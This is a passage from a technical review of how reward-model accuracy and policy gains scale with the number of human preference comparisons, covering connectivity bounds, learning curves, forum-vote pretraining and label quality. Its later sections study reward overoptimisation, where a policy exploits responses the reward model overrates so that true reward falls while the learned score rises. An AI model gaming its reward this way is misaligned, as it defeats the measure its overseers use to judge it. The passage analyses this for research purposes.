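Pukdee and colleagues combine connectivity with reward margins in a bound on pairwise accuracy. With high probability, for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C(n) / (k²c).

Here D is an unspecified constant, and C(n) measures how flexible the reward model is relative to the number of comparisons n. The argument is the same as for the earlier bound based on margin error, but with an upper limit on the test error in place of the error itself. If D stayed fixed, doubling every margin would make up for a fourfold drop in connectivity, because k is squared. But D contains the reciprocal of p(1 − p) at the largest possible margin, so it grows exponentially as the range of rewards widens.

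C(n) typically falls as 1/√n, so if connectivity halves, the bound requires four times as many comparisons to compensate. The large-sample formula requires at most twice as many.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the role of connectivity with the same kind of synthetic items that they used for the rank-normalisation experiment. They kept the true scores fixed and drew rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(α × true score). A strongly negative α gives mostly poor rejected responses, and a strongly positive one gives mostly good ones. The estimated connectivity peaked at 3.97 for α = −0.5 and fell to 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. (It can exceed 1 here because they divided by the variance of single scores, not of differences.)

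Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy was sometimes poor even when connectivity was high. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case definition of connectivity, since low connectivity means only that some reward functions are hard to learn, and the true one may not be among them. Poor accuracy at high connectivity needs another explanation, such as narrow margins or too few comparisons, because their argument explains only how accuracy could be good despite low connectivity.

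A second experiment supports the idea that margins matter. Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true scores by a factor β and chose the distribution of rejected responses to maximise connectivity. The better coverage improved accuracy over uniform sampling only when β was large, because with small β the labels were close to random. The optimisation also used the true scores, which a planner doesn't have.

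### Does lost coverage explain the best-of-N results?

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at large N in their best-of-N simulations to a loss of coverage. As N grows, the comparison graph approaches a star with the best response at its centre.

A star is not a bad design, though. Suppose there are m responses, each equally likely to be the rejected one, and let qᵢ be the chance that response i is the chosen one. For any scores θᵢ that sum to zero, the average squared difference on the training pairs is

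(Σθᵢ² + m Σqᵢθᵢ²) / (m − 1).

If all pairs are equally common, this equals 2Σθᵢ²/(m − 1). Since the second term can't be negative, even the largest N leaves at least half of that value, and connectivity is at least half what it would be with equally common pairs. That would at most double the data needed, which hardly explains a gap of 10 percentage points at 131,072 comparisons.

Wide margins are a more likely cause. At N = 8 the average margin is 7, and a label at that margin carries about 1/200 of the information of a label at a margin of 1. Connectivity depends only on which pairs annotators see, not on how predictable their choices are, so it doesn't reflect this effect.

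In the more realistic of the two settings, which used real prompts from UltraFeedback, measured connectivity also fell as N rose. Accuracy didn't fall, so connectivity was a poor predictor of accuracy there.

### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity for the four public datasets whose learned margins appeared earlier. Each reward model was a linear layer on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the test pairs came from UltraFeedback.

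| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity also have the lowest accuracy, and Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity explains differences that margins alone do not explain. UltraFeedback has higher accuracy than Stanford Human Preferences despite its lower connectivity, which they attribute to UltraFeedback's wider margins.

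This is weak evidence for a forecasting method. With only four datasets, a random ordering would match the accuracy ranking at least as well as connectivity does about one time in five. Adding a second quantity also makes almost any result easy to explain. SafeRLHF has a quarter of the connectivity of Anthropic's dataset but about the same accuracy. The margins come from the trained reward models, so a planner couldn't have used them before collecting the data. And because every model was trained on 10,000 pairs, the table doesn't show how many more pairs a poorly connected dataset would need.

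The datasets also differ in who labelled them. The test labels came from a Skywork reward model, so accuracy partly measures how closely each dataset's labels match that model's preferences. Connectivity doesn't reflect these differences. Reversing every label in UltraFeedback would leave its connectivity unchanged but lower its accuracy to far below 50%.

The absolute values are also puzzling, because UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test distribution should be 1, but the paper reports 0.0009. Some shortfall is normal, since 10,000 pairs give only a rough estimate of the covariance of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 features. But for well-behaved features, sampling noise in the training pairs alone would lower the value to about 0.13, more than 100 times the reported figure. The paper describes the linear version as the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so the calculation may have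 left out the division by test variation. If so, the values depend on the scale of the features and don't measure coverage of the test set.

Taken at face value, they make the accuracy bound useless. Even if every test margin were 8.8 and the training margin error were only 0.25, the bound for Stanford Human Preferences would guarantee an accuracy of at least −110%.

### Similarity between the two responses

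Shen and colleagues tested a much simpler measure. They used a small sentence-embedding model to turn each response into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of the two responses in each pair. Pairs with a similarity below 0.8 counted as "high information". They then trained some reward models on these pairs and others on random samples of the same size.

The choice made little difference for models with at least 1 billion parameters, but the 350-million-parameter model often reached higher accuracy with the dissimilar pairs. Larger models may already distinguish fairly similar responses well enough to learn from them, while a small model may need more obvious differences.

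Similarity is also a crude measure of coverage. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of the difference is 2 × (1 − similarity), so the threshold keeps pairs for which this value exceeds 0.4. Similarity therefore measures how much the responses differ, but not in which direction. A dataset that always pairs a long answer with a short one could score well and still teach a reward model nothing about accuracy or tone.

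The subject matter of the pairs had a larger effect. On RewardBench, a benchmark with separate tasks for chat, reasoning and safety, reward models trained on SafeRLHF did best on safety at every sample size, and Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 of its pairs outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Models trained on Anthropic's dataset, which consists of conversations about being helpful and harmless, did best on reasoning. A planner could have guessed the safety result, but the reasoning result would have been much harder to guess.

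### Which features and which test pairs?

Coverage always depends on the choice of features. Shen and colleagues found that similarities from different sentence embeddings were highly correlated, so the choice of embedding hardly mattered for their measure. It could matter more for eigenvalue measures, because two embeddings can give similar overall distances between responses but differ in how they represent a direction along which responses rarely vary.

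A coarse embedding can also make coverage look better than it is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) isolates the part of a reward model's loss that arises when an embedding maps distinguishable responses to the same point. This part is zero if the embedding keeps all responses distinct and large if it maps them all to one point. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one have the same features, no measure based on those features can detect that the dataset fails to cover the difference between them. Dropping features can only raise connectivity, since it leaves fewer directions in which coverage could be poor. A planner who picks the embedding with the best coverage score might therefore pick the one that discards the most information.

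Fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Training the whole network allows many more reward functions than training only the last layer, and connectivity can fall but not rise as the set of possible functions grows. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend measuring connectivity for a linear model first, because if it is poor there, it will be no better for a richer class that includes the linear model. A good result for the linear model doesn't guarantee a good one for the richer class. If a network were flexible enough to fit any scores, two reward functions could agree on every training comparison and disagree everywhere else, so connectivity would be zero for any finite dataset. Real reward models do learn from finite datasets, so training evidently doesn't pick the worst function that fits the data, which connectivity doesn't take into account.

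The planner also has to know which pairs the reward model will score. This is easy for a fixed benchmark, but in RLHF the pairs come from a policy that doesn't exist until training begins. The planner can use responses from the starting policy as test pairs, but training will move the policy away from them and towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If the comparisons never tested that direction, a coverage score based on the starting policy won't show the gap.

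Unlabelled features are probably more useful for choosing pairs than for forecasting how many to buy. Zhu and colleagues point out that an active learner would look for the pair whose feature difference z is covered worst by the existing comparisons, which is the pair with the largest zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z. If length differs in 1% of pairs, this rule would immediately select pairs of different lengths, and the planner wouldn't need to know whether annotators prefer long or short answers.

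## How does reward model accuracy grow with the number of comparisons?

Researchers have measured how much data reward models need by training them on increasing numbers of comparisons and testing them on held-out pairs. In many of the resulting learning curves, each doubling of the data adds a similar number of percentage points to pairwise accuracy. The gain per doubling varies at least fivefold between projects, and on some tests it is zero or negative.

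### About one point per doubling

In early work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on up to about 65,000 comparisons and, according to Shen and colleagues, estimated that each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by 1.1 points.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula that also includes the size of the model. They trained seven reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful response, and found that

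accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere it equates log(64) with 4.2, which is true only of the natural logarithm. A doubling of the data then adds 0.015 × log 2, or 1.04 points, almost the same as for summaries. With base 10 it would add only 0.45.

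The formula implies that raising accuracy by Δ takes e^(Δ/0.015) times as many comparisons, which is 7.4 times for three points and 28 times for five. Starting from 80,000 comparisons, a gain of three points would require 591,000, and the additional comparisons would cost about $660,000 at $1.30 each. This estimate also extrapolates far beyond the measurements, since the dataset had only about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons.

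In this formula, increasing model size improves accuracy less than adding data does. Multiplying the number of parameters by 4.4 raises accuracy only as much as doubling the number of comparisons, and going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters adds only 5.8 points.

Bai and colleagues trained on each comparison once, so they could measure a whole learning curve in a single training run by testing the model along the way. This takes much less compute than training a new model for every dataset size. However, they kept the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant, and a planner who lowers it towards the end of training may get a somewhat different curve.

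The formula failed on the second dataset tested, the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. Bai and colleagues found no simple rule that fit these curves, which changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. Even for conversations, the trends were less regular when they mixed helpfulness comparisons with comparisons about harmful responses.

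Neither the summary project nor the Llama 2 project collected enough comparisons to show where accuracy stops improving. Llama 2's reward model was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons, which is 5.5 doublings beyond the size of the summary dataset.

### Steeper curves on other datasets

The four datasets that Shen and colleagues used range from 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. SafeRLHF had the steepest curves, at the 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling mentioned earlier, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained least on every dataset. One of them, Llama 2 7B Chat, had already been trained on part of Anthropic's data, but it also gained little on datasets released after it was.

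A large model can gain less accuracy per doubling of the data and still need fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy, because it starts higher. For example, a model that starts at 70% and gains one point per doubling reaches 72% with fewer comparisons than a model that starts at 62% and gains three, if both start with the same amount of data. But once both have reached the same accuracy, the model that gains less per doubling needs many more comparisons for the next point.

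*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on increasing shares of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Average accuracy was 60.4% with 10% of the data, 63.1% with 20%, 64.8% with 30%, 65.6% with 40% and 64.9% with 50%. The paper describes this as diminishing returns beyond 30–40%, but each step of 10 percentage points is a smaller proportional increase in data than the one before. Doubling the data from 10% to 20% added 2.7 points of accuracy, and doubling it again to 40% added 2.5, so the gains per doubling hardly slowed before the dip at 50%. The dip may be chance, since the paper gives one figure per size and no error range.

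On the helpfulness part of the data, OPT-125M gained about 2.2 points of accuracy per doubling of comparisons, twice the gain given by the formula of Bai and colleagues, who collected that data. Some of the difference is probably due to the starting models. Bai and colleagues had already trained theirs on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so those models had less left to learn from the human comparisons.

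The most carefully measured curves are in *ResponseRank*, which trained 30 reward models at each of ten sizes, from 10% to 100% of MultiPref. With ordinary Bradley-Terry training and two passes through the data, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.5% over the first three doublings, or 0.9 points per doubling. The standard deviation across runs was 1 to 2 points, so a planner who trained one model at each size could easily see accuracy fall after a doubling.

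| Curve | Points per doubling | Data needed for three more points |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, steepest model (Shen and colleagues) | 4.7 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, OPT-125M, 10% to 40% of the data | 2.6 | 2.2 times |
| SafeRLHF, flattest model (Shen and colleagues) | 2.4 | 2.4 times |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 1.1 | 6.6 times |
| Helpfulness (Bai and colleagues) | 1.0 | 7.4 times |
| MultiPref, two passes (*ResponseRank*) | 0.9 | 10 times |

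The slopes differ by a factor of five, but the extra data needed for three more points (last column) differs by a factor of 15, from 60% of the original dataset to nine times its size. A planner who borrows a slope from another project could therefore badly misjudge how much data is needed, even if accuracy does grow with the logarithm of the data.

### Gains that don't carry over to other tests

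All six slopes in the table describe accuracy on pairs from the same source as the training data. When Shen and colleagues tested their Llama 2 7B Chat reward models on RewardBench, adding data made no difference for most datasets on most tasks, and sometimes made accuracy worse. They suggest that anyone releasing a preference dataset should report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the full set than on 10–25% of it.

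*ResponseRank* trained reward models on different amounts of MultiPref data, with three passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs stayed close to 71% at every size, but the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose from 33.2% with a tenth of the data to 52.6% with all of it. The gains on RewardBench 2 grew over the first three doublings, from 4.5 to 5.7 to 8.2 points. Someone who looked only at held-out accuracy would have seen little reason to collect more than the first tenth of the data.

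More comparisons can also lower accuracy if they were made on a different criterion from the one being tested. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising harmless responses, and vice versa. A refusal is usually the less helpful response and often the more harmless one, so adding helpfulness comparisons can make a model less accurate on harmlessness. Training on a mixture of the two solved most of this problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

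### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* (2025) is the largest study of how reward models improve with data, and it used no annotators. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once.

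StackExchange was chosen after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RMB, a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4 with human checks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% after training on StackExchange, 66.1% after Quora and 59.5% after Reddit. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 75.0%, although RMB covers much more than mathematics.

For the full runs, Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets. They looked for a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor. The results depended on the kind of test.

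- Adversarial tests contain responses with planted errors, or well-written responses that are irrelevant or incomplete. Loss followed a power law at all three model sizes.
- Objective tests have answers that can be checked, in mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved across the board.
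- Subjective tests use the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling at every model size, and in some cases it rose.

Given the results on objective tests, a planner who measures the learning curve on a small model to save compute could wrongly conclude that more data is useless, when a larger model would benefit from it.

The rises in loss are less worrying than they look, because loss can rise even when the model still ranks the responses in the same order. Suppose a reward model orders 65% of test pairs correctly and always predicts a margin of 1. Its average loss is 0.66. If it becomes more confident and predicts a margin of 2 on the same pairs, its loss rises to 0.83 but its accuracy stays at 65%.

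Wang and colleagues suspected that style caused the poor results on subjective tests. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while many human and GPT-4 judges continued to favor long, richly formatted answers. To test this, they combined each model's score with four measures of style and fitted the weights to the test labels, which also corrects for overconfidence. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, so style explains why the larger model had seemed no better. Neither model improved with more data, however, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. They suspect that the preferences of forum voters and test annotators also differ in ways unrelated to style.

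Their validation pairs also show that a single accuracy figure can combine two very different curves. Where voters preferred the longer answer, the model's accuracy was 82% very early in training and hardly changed afterwards. Where they preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57% and improved roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the longer answer wins in 60% of pairs, overall accuracy starts at 72%, and a 10-point gain on the pairs where the shorter answer wins raises it by only 4 points.

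The training loss of the largest model fell smoothly until about 12.6 million pairs and then dropped suddenly, which Wang and colleagues call a "moment of epiphany". Because the model saw each pair only once, this reflects an improvement on new pairs rather than memorisation. No forecast based on the first 12 million pairs would have included the drop, though it happened in a single run and may not be typical.

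*GRAM-R²* (2025) tested a reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging. The model's accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench generally rose as the pre-training data grew to 2.5 million examples, with most of the gain in the first 1.5 million. The examples included unlabelled data as well as labelled pairs, so the results don't show how many comparisons the model needed.

### Starting from a better model

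Forum votes are free, so a planner might use them to reduce the number of labels to buy. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both ordinary Qwen2.5 models and models already trained on the forum pairs. The fine-tuning datasets were HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). The table averages their results over 18 accuracy tests, all adjusted for style.

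| Model | Fine-tuning data | Without forum training | With forum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HelpSteer2, 7,000 | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| 7B | UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| 7B | RLHFlow, 800,000 | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| 72B | HelpSteer2, 7,000 | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| 72B | UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| 72B | RLHFlow, 800,000 | 82.0% | 82.3% |

Forum training helped most when there were few comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model reached almost the same average accuracy with 7,000 comparisons after forum training as with 800,000 without it. A formula that ignores the starting model would not account for this roughly hundredfold difference in the number of comparisons needed.

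The three datasets differ in more than size, so the table's rows don't form a single learning curve. Without forum training, going from 7,000 comparisons to 800,000 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 71% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on RMB's harmlessness test from 73% to 63%. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2 under specific guidelines, which may be why so few comparisons were so effective.

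The effect on individual tests also varied. The 72-billion-parameter model gained more than 8 points on two coding tests when fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, but its scores fell on seven of the 18 tests when fine-tuned on RLHFlow. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of this model that had been trained on 5, 10 or 15 million forum pairs. Most of the benefit had appeared by 5 million, and only the objective tests improved consistently after that.

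The choice of language model can matter as much as its size. Liu and colleagues trained several models on the same 26 million curated pairs and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family raised the average from 77.8% to 79.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.8%. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, OPT-125M trained on 30% of the harmlessness data was as accurate as Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model more than 50 times its size. That result is so odd that it may be due more to the training settings than to the models.

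Scaling laws for model size don't show how much preference data a reward model needs. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that a reward model's pre-training loss very closely followed a power law in its number of parameters. But this assumed enough data at every model size, and a planner is trying to work out how much data is enough.

### New prompts or more responses to the same ones

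Two datasets with the same number of labels can contain very different amounts of information. Hou, Du and colleagues tested this in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) with 11,000 mathematics questions. One series used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting with an eighth of them. The smallest dataset in each series had about 55,000 solutions, but these came from 11,000 questions in the first series and fewer than 1,400 in the second.

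Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions gave better reward models. Hou and colleagues tested the reward models by using them to choose among 4 or 64 solutions to new problems, and the advantage was larger with 64. More questions plausibly help because many solutions to one question share the same steps and mistakes, so the model learns less from the fortieth than from the first solution to a new question.

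The labels in this experiment marked single solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not fully apply to comparisons. If it does, a planner should count prompts as well as comparisons when reading a learning curve. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs per prompt, so their largest dataset of 300,000 comparisons covered only 1,000 prompts. A project with one comparison per prompt might need far fewer comparisons to get the same result.

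### Better labels instead of more labels

The curve for Skywork's curated pairs kept rising when uncurated pairs added almost nothing. Unlike the data behind the other curves, the curated pairs were collected to target the reward model's weaknesses. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs that the current model got wrong or was unsure about, then collected more pairs like them. For each checked pair, they retrieved up to 8 × (1 − p) similar ones, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the full 8 if it chose wrongly. A planner who orders comparisons at random should therefore expect a flatter curve.

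Liu and colleagues also measured how much the annotation method matters. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs, each by a different method, and compared the resulting reward models with one trained only on the initial data, which averaged 71.0% across benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4% when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 72.1% when they had notes on the type of task and what to look for. It rose to 74.2% when they followed a full protocol that included search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and running code.

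The full protocol thus gained 2.8 points over the simplest method. If the slope found by Bai and colleagues applied here, getting the same gain just by collecting more data would take about 6.5 times as much. This comparison is rough because the tests are different, and labels made with the full protocol surely cost more. But unless they cost several times more, the money is probably better spent on improving the labels than on collecting more of them.

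Wrong labels help to explain why the uncurated data was so disappointing. Curation had discarded 14 million of the project's 40 million pairs. When Liu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in these pairs and added them to the training data, the average score of their best model rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. Swapping wouldn't have helped if the pairs had simply been uninformative, so many of their labels must have been wrong. Once corrected, the pairs were useful even on top of 26 million others.

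### When a flat curve hides progress

A learning curve can level off because the reward model has stopped improving, or because the test labels are too noisy to show the improvement. Suppose 16% of test labels are flipped at random, so that even a perfect model would match only 84% of them. A reward model that orders 95% of pairs correctly will match 80.6% of the labels. If more data halves its errors, it will match 82.3%, and if its errors halve again, 83.2%. The curve appears to level off just below 84%, although the model now makes a quarter as many errors as it did at first.

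Label noise can also be wrongly blamed for a flat curve. Accuracy on MultiPref levelled off at 71% with three passes through the data, but two passes gave more than 74% on the same kind of test pairs, so 71% was not the limit set by noise. The third pass probably made the models memorise individual labels. Wang and colleagues list noisy labels among the possible reasons for their flat subjective curves. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% on the Chatbot Arena test after training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs, but the best model of Liu and colleagues later reached 79.8% on Arena preferences from the same benchmark. Unless that model had trained on very similar pairs, the labels allowed much higher accuracy than 62.8%.

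Reward model accuracy on the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues may be close to its ceiling. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If we treat the two groups as one pool of annotators, even a perfect reward model would match at most 75% of single labels. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because the reward models also did several points worse on these pairs than on the full test set. But the formula predicts 71.5% accuracy for a 52-billion-parameter model with 80,000 comparisons, so three more points would bring it to 74.5%. The estimate that this gain takes 7.4 times as much data assumes that accuracy keeps rising at the same rate. If gains slow near the ceiling, the planner will need more data.

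## How many comparisons does a better policy need?

Reward model accuracy on held-out pairs rises fairly steadily with data, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a policy will improve. Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, even if they are rare. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one kind of bad response, and 1 in 1,000 responses is of that kind. Only about 2 in 1,000 test pairs include one, so pairwise accuracy barely falls. But if a policy generates 1,000 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of returning a bad one. A training set of 10,000 random comparisons would contain only about 20 of these responses, so training could easily fail to correct the mistake.

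### Best-of-N sampling and the divergence budget

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one to return. (In earlier sections, best-of-N selection created training pairs.) Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself.

Either way, researchers measure how far the new policy π has moved from the original policy π₀ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

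K = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the two policies write response y, and the average is over the new policy's responses. A policy that writes only the best tenth of the original's responses, in the same proportions as before, has K = log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-N sampling, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. A limit on K is a divergence budget.

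### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured true reward with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had the gold model label 100,000 comparisons and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. As in Stiennon and colleagues' summary experiment, true reward rose at first as K grew, then fell while the learned score kept rising, which is called overoptimisation.

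Random errors alone wouldn't produce this fall. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise with a quarter of the true reward's variance, and both are normally distributed. A response that scores 3 points above average is then only 2.4 points better on average, but true reward still increases with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

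With d = √K, two formulas fit the true reward R well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means earlier overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the highest reward the policy can reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

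Gao and colleagues could predict the peak reward for reward models of different sizes because α and β changed smoothly with size. They found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the true reward substantially, but making four passes through the same data instead of one did not raise it.

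They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or more parameters. If this holds generally, a planner could forecast the loss and use it to estimate the policy gain.

### What M comparisons can achieve

Aouad and colleagues derived a rule for the number of comparisons, M. Their model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a new policy uses the labels to pick a suitable response. The original policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The gain Δ is the new policy's average reward minus μ.

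Two separate arguments limit the gain. One concerns the divergence budget. For any t > 0, a general inequality about averages under two distributions gives

tΔ ≤ K + log E₀[e^(t(R − μ))],

where E₀ is the average under the original policy. For normally distributed rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

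The other argument concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels reveal nothing about the rest, whose expected reward stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The policy can't do better than always picking the best of these, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. With a small correction for prompts that no compared response suits, the two limits combine to

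Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when M is large. Suppose annotators compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. With a large enough budget, picking the highest-ranked suitable response gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). The factor of √2 arises because log √M is half of log M. If the labels are noisy, the policy can rank responses by their share of wins instead, and the resulting loss of reward shrinks to zero as M grows.

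The gain is therefore of order √min(log M, K), so it grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If K is not the constraint, raising the number of effective comparisons, pM, from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the predicted gain by a factor of √(11.5/9.2), or about 12%. If every comparison is effective, the extra 90,000 would cost $117,000 at $1.30 each. Doubling the gain predicted for 10,000 effective comparisons would take a total of 10¹⁶.

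The forecast also depends on p, a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, which the planner doesn't know. If p is 1%, the same order raises pM from 100 to 1,000 and increases the predicted gain by 22%.

The recommended divergence budget K grows in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

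*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a result that looks far more optimistic, but for an objective that includes a fixed penalty for straying from the original policy. If the data cover the best policy's responses, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best achievable objective is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the shortfall takes only twice the data. The penalty keeps the best policy within a limited distance of the original. More data therefore bring the learned policy closer to a fixed ceiling, whereas in the law of Aouad and colleagues the ceiling rises as the budget grows with the data.

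### Testing the law with a larger gold model

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then applied best-of-N sampling to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward that each reward model achieved at any N. This measure assumes that optimisation stops at the best N, which a planner can't identify without access to the true reward.

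For each setting, they fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the peak gain at ten values of M. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each curve explains.

| Reward model, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
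| 4B, noiseless, weighted | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The weighted method approximates ideal reinforcement learning by giving each sampled response a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Both √log M and log M fit much better than √M or M. Log M fits almost as well as √log M, and slightly better for the 0.6-billion-parameter model with noisy labels. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two at that model size, but favored √log M for the larger models with noiseless labels.

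The choice between them matters mainly for long extrapolations. Suppose both curves pass through the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At 3 million comparisons, log M predicts a further gain equal to 37% of the rise between those two points, and √log M predicts 30%. Repeating the whole rise would take a total of 150 million comparisons under log M and about 1.2 billion under √log M. The starting value a also matters, since the 12% figure assumes that a is zero. If a = −b, the same tenfold increase raises the gain by 18%.

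The close fit also doesn't confirm the theory behind the law. Each response in the experiment appeared in only one comparison, so in the Gaussian model the labels would show only which response won each pair. Winners average 0.56σ above the mean, and nothing would distinguish one winner from another, so the gain would never exceed 0.56σ, however large M became. The measured gains kept growing because real reward models learn features that responses share, which the theory represents only through p.

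Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the reward model with the smallest M, 600, took only one step, while the one with M = 300,000 took 500. The curve therefore mixes the effect of more data with the effect of more training.

### Training a policy instead of sampling from it

Best-of-N sampling and weighting don't train a new policy, and the gains from training may be smaller. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy against a 32-billion-parameter reward model, using four responses per prompt. The policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7% to 53.5%. On reasoning benchmarks, the gains from training were much smaller than those from best-of-N sampling with the same reward models.

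Policy training had more than 200,000 prompts available, and the number of prompts didn't limit the results. Most benchmark scores levelled off early, although the learned reward kept rising. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model, with an average improvement on reasoning tasks of 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 for one with 200 billion. These experiments didn't vary the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so they don't show how many are needed. But they suggest that a best-of-N curve will overstate how much extra comparisons improve a trained policy.

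### Choosing comparisons as labels arrive

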